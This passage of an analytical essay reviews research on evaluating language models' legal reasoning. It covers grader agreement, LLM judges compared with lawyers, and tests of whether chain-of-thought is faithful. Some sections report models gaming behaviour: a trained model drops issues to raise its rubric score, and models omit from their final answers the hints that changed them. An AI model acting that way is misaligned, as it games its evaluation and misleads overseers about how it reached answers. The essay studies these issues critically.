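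Most of the 15 models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's argument that training on vast amounts of text gives a model a good sense of ordinary usage. They report that in a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5's answers were fairly stable across wordings when it could reason first, but still often differed from human opinion. Wording can also affect answers to settled questions. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote LegalBench scenarios as calm and distressed members of the public might phrase them, and found that the effect on three frontier models ranged from almost nothing to significant.

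Other studies compare how much answers vary among models and among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as hours of notice before a landlord enters a home. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favor companies and the government more than people's answers did. The models' answers varied less partly because each model was asked the same question 20 times, and one person asked 20 times would probably not vary much either.

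These studies measure outcomes in more detail, but they don't measure reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, and Patel and colleagues told the models to give no reasons. A model whose answer changes when "yes or no" becomes "no or yes" is plainly responding to something other than the law, but a model can also give a stable answer for bad reasons. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gets somewhat closer to reasoning by comparing which factors influence models' and people's judgments. In negligence cases, both gave social norms more weight than economic considerations, but models were more sensitive to those norms than people were.

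*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) avoids the lack of a right answer by choosing contract questions where the aim is to recover the term the parties would have written. It reports that this term can be recovered accurately from the surrounding context. This approach makes accuracy measurable, but only for questions where everyone agrees on the aim.

A benchmark that allows only one label for an unclear text can also penalize a model for treating the text as ambiguous. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.60 on a legal classification task, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering. The researchers attribute the gap to the reasoning models' "excessively critical handling of ambiguity". A lawyer would need to read the models' objections to judge whether the handling was excessive, because that depends on how clear the texts were.

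## How far graders of legal reasoning agree

Grading reasoning takes judgment, unlike matching labels, so two graders may disagree. Reliability is how much graders agree with each other. Validity is how well their grades measure what they are meant to measure, which here is the quality of the legal reasoning.

Graders can be reliable without being valid. Two graders who both gave longer answers higher marks would agree closely, but they would be measuring length. Validity still requires agreement, because marks that depend mostly on who did the grading can't measure anything well.

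### When 96% agreement means nothing

Suppose two graders check whether each analysis in a batch of 100 discusses a certain legal step. In one batch nearly every analysis includes the step, and in another about half do.

| | Step nearly always present | Step present half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say "present" | 96 | 48 |
| Both say "missing" | 0 | 48 |
| They disagree | 4 (2 each way) | 4 (2 each way) |
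| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.92 |

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. In the first batch each grader said "present" 98% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, of the analyses. The graders never agreed that a step was missing, but they had almost no missing steps to find, so there is no evidence that they can recognize one and little evidence that they can't.

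Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar principle and can handle several graders and numerical scales. Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently, and would be about 0.96 for the batch where kappa is −0.02. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses Gwet's coefficient for two legal annotators who rated a model's summaries of court judgments. Most of their ratings were near the top of a five-point scale. The coefficient never fell below 0.93, although on one criterion the annotators gave identical ratings only 64% of the time. A single agreement figure can therefore make agreement look better or worse than it is unless we also know how much the marks varied.

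### The figures side by side

The correlations in the table, *r* and ρ, show whether two graders put responses in a similar order. They are not affected if one grader is consistently stricter than the other.

| Study | What the graders decided | People with people | LLM judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (LEGIT) | Points for each issue and for the order | α = 0.87 | α = 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini models |
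| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Article 10) | How comprehensive each step is | α = 0.09; 87% within one point | ρ = 0.16 to 0.33 |
| The same study | Whether each step is present | κ = 0.14; 97% identical | 96% to 98% identical |
| Yu and colleagues (MSLR) | Grade A, B or C | – | 87.96% identical |
| Fan and colleagues (LEXam) | One mark out of 10 | *r* = 0.70; weighted κ = 0.49 | Judges closer to the other experts than each expert was |
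| Nagl and colleagues (BenGER) | Marks on German law solutions | – | *r* = 0.64; κ = 0.40 for pass or fail |
| Karp and colleagues (Polish exam) | Marks out of 100 | One jury | 88, 90 and 85 from the judge; 37, 30 and 8 from the jury |

LEGIT's lawyers agreed more than the Article 10 study's law students did, but the difference is smaller than it appears from their scores of 0.87 (almost perfect agreement) and 0.09 (hardly any).

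### What the Korean lawyers agreed on

Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups, marked responses to 44 LEGIT cases issue by issue. The alpha of 0.87 measures their agreement on the total score calculated from those marks, and half of that score depends on the final order.

Agreement about the order can produce a high alpha by itself. Suppose half the orders are right, so that the order points are 0 or 5 equally often, with a variance of 6.25. Suppose too that the lawyers always agree about the order but give completely unrelated points for the issues, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Alpha would still be about:

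$$\frac{6.25}{6.25 + 1.25^2} = 0.80$$

The lawyers agreed much more closely on the issues. Lee and colleagues publish counts for 299 marks, and the two groups chose the same option (not covered, covered but wrong, or covered and right) on 223 of them, or 75%. That gives a kappa of about 0.58, which is respectable but well short of 0.87.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the LLM judge that graded LEGIT's main results, had one of the two highest levels of agreement with the lawyers, an alpha of 0.74. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.67. The table compares Gemini's marks with those of one group of lawyers.

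| Lawyers' mark | Gemini: not covered | Gemini: covered but wrong | Gemini: covered and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered (144) | 65 | 29 | 50 |
| Covered but wrong (68) | 7 | 41 | 20 |
| Covered and right (79) | 1 | 2 | 76 |

Gemini credited the responses with covering 79 of the 144 issues that the lawyers had marked as not covered. The lawyers found that the responses covered 51% of the issues, while Gemini found that they covered 75%. The lawyers were stricter even though their instructions told them to apply a loose standard to coverage. Lee and colleagues explain that the AI judges mistake similar legal concepts for the same one. GPT-4.1 therefore probably covered fewer issues than the reported figure of about 7 in 10.

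Lee and colleagues also had the LLM judges give each response one overall mark from 0 to 10, with the court's judgment for reference. Across pairs of the five GPT and Gemini judges, alpha averaged 0.81 for the issue-by-issue points and 0.56 for the overall mark. A few pairs agreed as well or better on the overall mark, but alpha for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.82 to 0.26. This is the best direct comparison of the two methods, but it covers only LLM judges because nobody asked the lawyers for an overall mark.

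### Students who gave mostly fours and fives

The Article 10 study says its three students agreed "almost always" and blames the low alpha on marks that cluster at the top of the scale. That explanation is partly right, but the 87% of ratings within one point is weak evidence of agreement. If graders handed out marks at random, with 45% fives, 40% fours and 15% threes, they would land within a point of each other about 87% of the time:

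$$1 - 2 \times 0.45 \times 0.15 \approx 0.87$$

The students may well be able to tell a thorough analysis from a thin one, but GPT-5.4 wrote few thin ones for them to grade.

Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded the same material. Their marks for comprehensiveness agreed at an alpha of 0.41 but correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

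That may be true, but these numbers don't establish it. An alpha of 0.41 is itself below the usual threshold, and on conciseness the judges managed only 0.08. The students' average is also a shaky standard. If we treat alpha as the share of variation in one student's marks that reflects real differences, the share for the average of three students is:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

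Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the students' average would then be only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks much better when compared with 0.48 rather than 1, though Claude's 0.16 still looks poor.

A more worrying sign is that the students saw the most serious problems in the last step, necessity, while the LLM judges, with two of the three prompts, gave their lowest marks to the step before it, on the restriction's aim. Necessity is usually the hardest question in these cases, and it split the court in *Tergek*.

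Even strong agreement among LLM judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tests models on magistrate-level legal tasks, and its four LLM judges ranked the models almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality, but a shared preference for polished style could equally explain it.

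### When a model grades itself

For MSLR, legal experts graded 380 analyses, 20 from each of the 19 models, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same grade (A, B or C) to 87.96% of them. There is no chance-corrected figure, but the models' average scores ranged from about 15 to 95, so the grades must have varied widely. That makes the agreement more impressive than the 87% in the Article 10 study.

The experts' overall agreement with DeepSeek-R1's grades doesn't show whether the model can be trusted to grade its own work, to which it gave the highest score, 94.82. Only 20 of the 380 analyses were its own, so overall agreement could still have been as high as 95% if the experts had rejected all 20 of those grades. DeepSeek-R1 may have written the best analyses, and its recall of the reference points was the third highest. Publishing the experts' grades for those 20 analyses would help show whether it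 graded them reliably.

Fan and colleagues sensibly guard against a model favoring its own answers. LEXam uses three judges from different model families and counts only the lowest mark, so one judge's bias toward its own answer can't raise the final mark unless the other two are also generous.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the LLM judges could stand in for a human expert. Three experts gave 50 answers marks out of 10. Their marks differed by an average of 1.95 points, and the gap between their correlation (0.70) and their kappa (0.49) suggests that some were consistently stricter than others. The researchers then left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or the LLM judges came closer to the average of the other two. The judges came closer in 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 comparisons, depending on which expert was left out.

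This is strong evidence that the LEXam judges can replace one of these experts, but the test favors graders whose marks stay near the average. A judge that avoids extreme marks has an advantage over an expert who gives a 2 to an answer that deserves it. The result also doesn't necessarily hold for other exams. Nagl and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 15 model-written solutions in German law, with an allowance in the judge's favor, and their judge failed to match any of the five human reviewers.

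The mismatch was worst on the Polish exam, even though Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Criterion | Jury: GPT-4.1, Claude, Bielik | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Language (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the jury's on two of the three judgments, but its marks for law were far off. Its marks for the best and worst judgments differed by 5 points, compared with 29 for the jury, so subtracting a fixed amount for leniency wouldn't correct them. The sample is only three judgments and one grading model from 2024, but an error of 28 points out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance.

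### Why narrow points help

Under the Polish criterion for legal provisions, a grader checks whether the judgment uses "existing, necessary and applicable laws". The grader has to work out which laws those are, find them in the text, and decide how many points to deduct for each omission. LEGIT's lawyers had to decide only whether a response addressed a particular argument and reached a particular conclusion, because the rubric already specified what mattered and how much.

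LEGIT's overall mark leaves much more to the judge's discretion. Under the instructions, a response that handles about half the issues correctly gets 3 if the order is wrong and 7 if the order is right. The instructions don't cover a response that addresses every issue but gets the order wrong, so each judge has to decide how to score one.

*GreekBarBench* tested an intermediate approach in which Greek lawyers highlighted the parts of each model answer that deal with the facts, the cited articles and the analysis, and marked the crucial words within them. LLM judges graded answers with and without these highlights. The researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with two lawyers on which of two models is better and how certain that is. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a judge undecided about every pair would score at least 0.5.

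| Judge | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The Article 10 study cites this as evidence that judges match experts only with such rubrics, but that claim is too strong. The highlights helped five of the seven judges tested and hurt two, and Gemma did fairly well without them. The comparison also covers only five models, which gives ten pairs.

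Graders sometimes agree on overall judgments. LEXam's experts agreed moderately well when they gave each response a single mark and had a professor's answer for comparison. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge matched the consensus of three legally trained annotators on 84% of 500 comparisons between two pieces of reasoning, with a kappa of 0.756. Choosing the better of two responses is easier than placing one on a scale, because graders don't have to agree on what each score means. Detailed points make agreement more likely, but agreement also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. LEGIT's responses came from 12 models of very different strength, while the Article 10 study's all came from one strong model.

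### What a checklist leaves out

Lee and colleagues' instructions to the lawyers include an example that shows what narrow points miss. A plaintiff argues that an official penalty is too harsh because there was no intent or negligence, the violations were few and minor, and the resulting harm is severe. A response that discusses whether the penalty was excessive gets full credit for covering the issue, even if it mentions none of those grounds. This makes the marking easier to agree on, but it gives full credit to responses that leave out the substance of the plaintiff's argument.

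A longer checklist could include each ground, but it would still leave out a good argument that the court never considered. It would also be hard to use for judging qualities of the analysis as a whole, such as whether it gives the most space to the point that decides the case.

When developers use checklists for training, a model can also learn to earn points without improving at what the points were meant to measure. The copy of Gemma 3 4B that Lee and colleagues trained on LEGIT scores is a mild example.

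| Average points | Before training | After training | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 1.82 | 2.61 | 5 |
| Issues covered | 1.19 | 1.07 | 2 |
| Issues covered and correctly decided | 1.00 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Total | 4.02 | 4.81 | 10 |

Total points for issues rose only from 2.19 to 2.20, so almost all of the improvement came from the order. After training, the model raised fewer issues but decided a larger share of them correctly, up from about 56% to 70%.

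A model can learn to drop issues even though LEGIT never deducts points for raising one, because a wrong conclusion on an issue can lead to a wrong order, which loses the model 5 points. In a case with seven issues, covering one earns 2/7 of a point, and deciding it correctly earns another 3/7. If the model has an even chance of deciding the issue correctly, raising it adds half a point on average, before counting any effect on the order. Leaving it out therefore gives a higher expected score whenever raising it would cut the chance of a correct order by more than 10 percentage points. A client would usually prefer a lawyer who raises the doubtful issue and says it is doubtful.

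Adding law to the prompt instead of training the model raised all three parts of the score, so answers can satisfy a rubric better without leaving issues out.

Gemma 3 27B, the judge that set the rewards, was also weak, as its alpha with the lawyers was only 0.40. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the final test so that the trained model couldn't benefit from quirks of the training judge. But the two judges agreed with each other at 0.66, so they may share some mistakes. Lee and colleagues report no lawyers' marks for the trained model.

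### What this means for scoring labels

These results strengthen the practical case for labels. LEGIT's lawyers worked for 12.78 hours at about $187 an hour to mark 44 responses twice, or roughly $27 per marking. Having lawyers mark all 300 test cases once for all 12 models would cost nearly $100,000. An LLM judge is far cheaper, but then the score depends on a model that may give credit for issues the response never covered. A label-matching program avoids this problem, and good writing in a wrong analysis doesn't affect the score.

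These results don't show that final-answer labels measure reasoning. Checking whether the answer is "California" doesn't test which rule the model used, even if the checking is perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a flawed grader, since it gave the same mark as the lawyers on only about 63% of the individual issues, but it does at least grade the analysis.

Rankings from LLM judges are safer to use than their scores. Nagl and colleagues found that replacing their judge with another raised or lowered the scores but kept the order of the systems. In the Article 10 study, all three students and all three LLM judges put the three prompts in the same order. But on the Polish exam, GPT-4o ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, while the jury ranked GPT-4.1 above Claude. An LLM judge can therefore support a claim that one model's written reasoning is better than another's if lawyers have checked a sample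 of its marks, including marks for models from the judge's own family. Claiming that a model covers 70% of the issues needs more checking than this, because that number can fall by a third when lawyers do the counting.

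## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

An analysis that every grader considers excellent might still be unfaithful, because the model might have reached its answer in some other way. Reading the text more closely can't settle this, so researchers run experiments. They put a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they alter or remove reasoning steps and check whether the answer changes.

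### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California. A researcher adds the sentence "A law professor thinks the answer is Texas", and the model switches to Texas. If the model's written reasoning discusses only where BusinessMart sells its goods, it omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer the user seemed to favor, the rate across all models was 53.9%.

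These percentages depend on how acknowledgments are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 runs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a separate keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, though part of the gap could be because final answers are shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

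Only a handful of the questions concern law, and few clients' questions contain a planted hint. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning in prompts without hints. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered Yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each. The models seem to have been biased toward Yes and then produced arguments to support it.

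### Altering the steps

A more direct test is to alter the written reasoning. In the BusinessMart analysis, a researcher could change "the headquarters are in California" to "the headquarters are in Florida" and have the model continue from there. If it concludes "Florida", the answer depended on that step. If it still concludes "California", the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the written reasoning or may have corrected the error from the facts.

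Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The models' answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Question difficulty may explain some of that variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the program could do so long before the text gave any sign of the answer. Stopping the model once the program was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, it cut the text by only up to 30%, and the reasoning seemed genuine. If law is similar, a model is more likely to have already settled on its answer when it explains why "Car" can't be a trademark for cars than when it analyzes a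 four-step bankruptcy problem.

### Swapping the law

Nobody seems to have published a test that edits a language model's written legal reasoning partway through. In the closest study, *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts and changed the law. For example, they might ask whether a state violated a prisoner's right to private life, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. They tested seven models with downloadable weights on three LexGLUE tasks and a set of confidentiality agreements, usually with 30 cases for each combination of model and pair of laws.

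The models named the right law in 67% to 100% of their outputs, as the prompt told them to. But changing the law changed the verdict in only 30% to 77% of the human rights and Supreme Court cases. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a law doesn't reliably show whether the verdict depends on it.

But a verdict can correctly stay the same, for example when a state has violated neither right. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the two correct answers differ. For the confidentiality agreements, where the model had to say whether a contract imposes a particular obligation, verdicts changed in 50% to 67% of these cases.

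Ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, independently, its verdict changes when both answers are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{change}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

The models were 58% to 77% accurate on this task, which gives 51% to 64%, almost exactly what Sadhu and colleagues observed. A model that ignored the obligation in the question would never have changed its verdict, so the models responded to the law they were asked about but often applied it wrongly.

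Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case in CaseHOLD passages with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone. The models' choice changed at most 22% of the time. A good lawyer's choice might not change at all, since the surrounding text may be enough to identify the ruling, as the researchers acknowledge.

Changed-fact tests have a different limitation, because a model could update its prediction directly from the new fact and then write reasons to match. In *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases. The paper treats updated predictions as evidence that the written reasoning drives them, but they could also arise in this way.

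### Reasoning that the provider does not show

Outside researchers can't edit the reasoning of many commercial models because they never see it. But OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the study of freedom of expression cases, reports how much of it GPT-5.4 used.

| Prompt | Hidden reasoning (tokens per case) | Visible assessment (tokens per case) | Cases with an empty summary |
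|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Official guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

The summary is OpenAI's own short account of the hidden reasoning, and even when it exists, it may leave out or misreport what mattered. The researchers warn that the reasons stated in a fluent assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision. The token counts don't show that the stated reasons differed from the hidden reasoning, either. The hidden text, which only OpenAI could check, could be a rough draft of the same analysis, or it could contain a guess based on how often the Court finds a violation.

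### A perfect LSAT score

Researchers can sometimes switch this reasoning off. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, which tests logic and reading and requires no legal knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still earns the top score of 180.

Two of the models could also answer without a thinking phase, in which a model generates reasoning before its answer. Ku tested these two with and without that phase, on the 2025 exam and on 1,037 older questions.

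| | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 exam | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 exam | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5, older questions | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, older questions | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The largest drop, almost 8 points, is a difference of six questions. The older questions give a more precise estimate of about 3 points, but some of them may have been in the models' training data, and a model can give a memorized answer without thinking.

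Removing the thinking phase lowered the scores, so it must contribute something. On the older questions, Claude lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning and almost nothing in reading comprehension, which fits the idea that the written reasoning helps it work through inferences. But Ku removed the whole phase at once, so the experiment doesn't show which steps mattered, or whether the content mattered more than the extra computation.

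It also doesn't show that the thinking resembles a person's. A chess program also plays better with more time, but it searches through far more positions than any grandmaster could. To show a resemblance, Ku would have needed to compare the models' steps or mistakes with those of human test-takers. Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did worse when they told it to follow legal experts' path, which is a small hint that the steps that help a model may not be the ones a lawyer would take.

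The style of the reasoning is not evidence of resemblance either. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 write the same kind of reasoning but scored only 53% to 63%. On one question about the history of paper money, DeepSeek-R1 found the assumption the argument needed, while one of the small models chose another option because it "seems like a necessary assumption."

### Judges who did not mention sympathy

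Comparing a model's reasoning with a lawyer's is difficult partly because lawyers' written reasons may not reflect how they reached their answers either. The legal realists, an American legal movement of the early 20th century, doubted that judicial opinions report how judges decide. Hutcheson (1929), a federal judge, described in *The Judgment Intuitive* how he would study the materials, brood over the case and wait for a hunch about the right result. He gave the logical argument afterwards, in the opinion.

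A hunch may reflect skill rather than prejudice. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads people to the right conclusion. An experienced judge may recognize the decisive point in a case before being able to explain it.

An experiment by Spamann and Klöhn suggests that judges' written reasons can also omit less respectable influences on their decisions. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. They varied whether the precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and compared the results with those of the judges and of law students. The table shows how often each group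 upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it.

| Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This closely resembles a hint test in which the defendant's character is the hint and the acknowledgment rate is zero.

The evidence is thin, since each version of the case went to only about eight judges. The judges had an hour, and their explanations averaged 93 words. Three judges voted to overturn the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, apparently by mistake. If those three had the sympathetic defendant, the real effect is smaller than it appears in the table. Posner and Saran also note that a judge could think remorse is evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes, which would make it legally relevant.

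GPT-4o's explanations also did not reliably show what determined its decisions. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions, but it still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. In some of these, it may have been explaining why the precedent did not control the case, but a reader who took the mentions to mean that precedent decided the outcome would often have been wrong.

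### Whether a good opinion is enough

Legal theorists distinguish how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. This lets them accept much of what Hutcheson said without giving up on legal reasoning. A scientist can think of a hypothesis in a dream, and other scientists will still judge it by the evidence. Similarly, a decision that began as a hunch can be legally sound if the opinion supports it.

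Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and were safe from hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even if its opinions do not stem from human judgment. The first principle in a draft of the paper is "Evaluate the Result, Not the Process." The argument is strong for the parties to a single case, who mainly need reasons that they can check and challenge on appeal. Nobody inspects a human judge's thoughts before accepting a judgment, so requiring this of a machine would hold it to a stricter standard.

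Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that how a machine reaches a decision matters even if it always predicts what a good judge would decide. The machine would base its predictions on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, which Afrouzi considers an undesirable basis for judging. Volokh could answer that a losing party who receives a correct and well-explained decision has little to complain about.

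A more practical reply is that people read an opinion to learn how the court will treat similar facts, and an unfaithful opinion is a bad guide to that. A lawyer who read only the opinions from the war crimes experiment would tell the next defendant that the precedent is what matters, but the votes suggest that showing remorse would also help.

An opinion-writing competition might not reveal a model's bias. In a close case such as *Tergek*, a skilled writer can produce a good opinion for either side. A model that favored governments in every close case could win every time, and its bias would show only in the pattern of its decisions. A single model might also decide thousands of cases, so the same bias would affect all of them.

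Faithful reasons would make a biased model easier to predict, but researchers who suspect a bias can also find it by changing facts that should not matter and seeing whether the answer changes, as Spamann and Klöhn did with judges. This works even if the provider hides the model's reasoning.

### What human-like reasoning would look like

The same method can give "human-like" a testable meaning. If a model reasons as lawyers do, it should tend to make mistakes on the same questions as lawyers, and changes in the facts should shift its answers about as much as they shift lawyers' answers.

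A model and a group of lawyers can have the same score but get different questions wrong. If each answers 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Agreement well above 68% would suggest that they find the same questions hard.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives an example of equal scores with different mistakes. It reused an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger would get $750,000 for pain and suffering and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000. Judges assigned to Wyoming had to follow a firm rule, which was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard, under which the governing law comes from whichever state has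 the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment treats that as the state where both people lived.

| | Expected law applied, overall | Under Wyoming's rule | Under South Dakota's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 52% | about 77% | about 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The judges' overall figure is close to the South Dakota one because most of them seem to have received that version.)

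GPT-4.1's total was almost the same as the judges', but it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the rule. The judges followed the firm rule more often than the standard. They applied the damages cap in 31% of cases, although the expected law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. Most of the opinions don't mention the effect of the cap.

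Some models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 4, did share the judges' reluctance to apply the cap. This could reflect human-like reasoning, but Posner and Saran point out that the training data may contain the widespread view that such caps are unfair. A model could pick up that preference from texts without weighing justice against the rule as a judge might.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the expected law in every run, so on this test the most capable models differed most from the judges. That doesn't necessarily make them better judges, because Posner and Saran think some departures from the expected answer may not have been errors. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, and a court could reasonably give more weight to where the accident happened.

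The comparison also depends on which people researchers choose. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o decided more like the law students than the judges. Posner and Saran tried to bring it closer to the judges by telling it to consider sympathy, and the average gap between how often GPT-4o and the judges upheld the conviction fell from 21 to 18 points. But GPT-4o still did not treat sympathetic defendants more leniently. The gap narrowed only because GPT-4o stopped following the precedent, so its decisions moved slightly closer to the judges' for a reason unrelated to how the judges seem to have decided.
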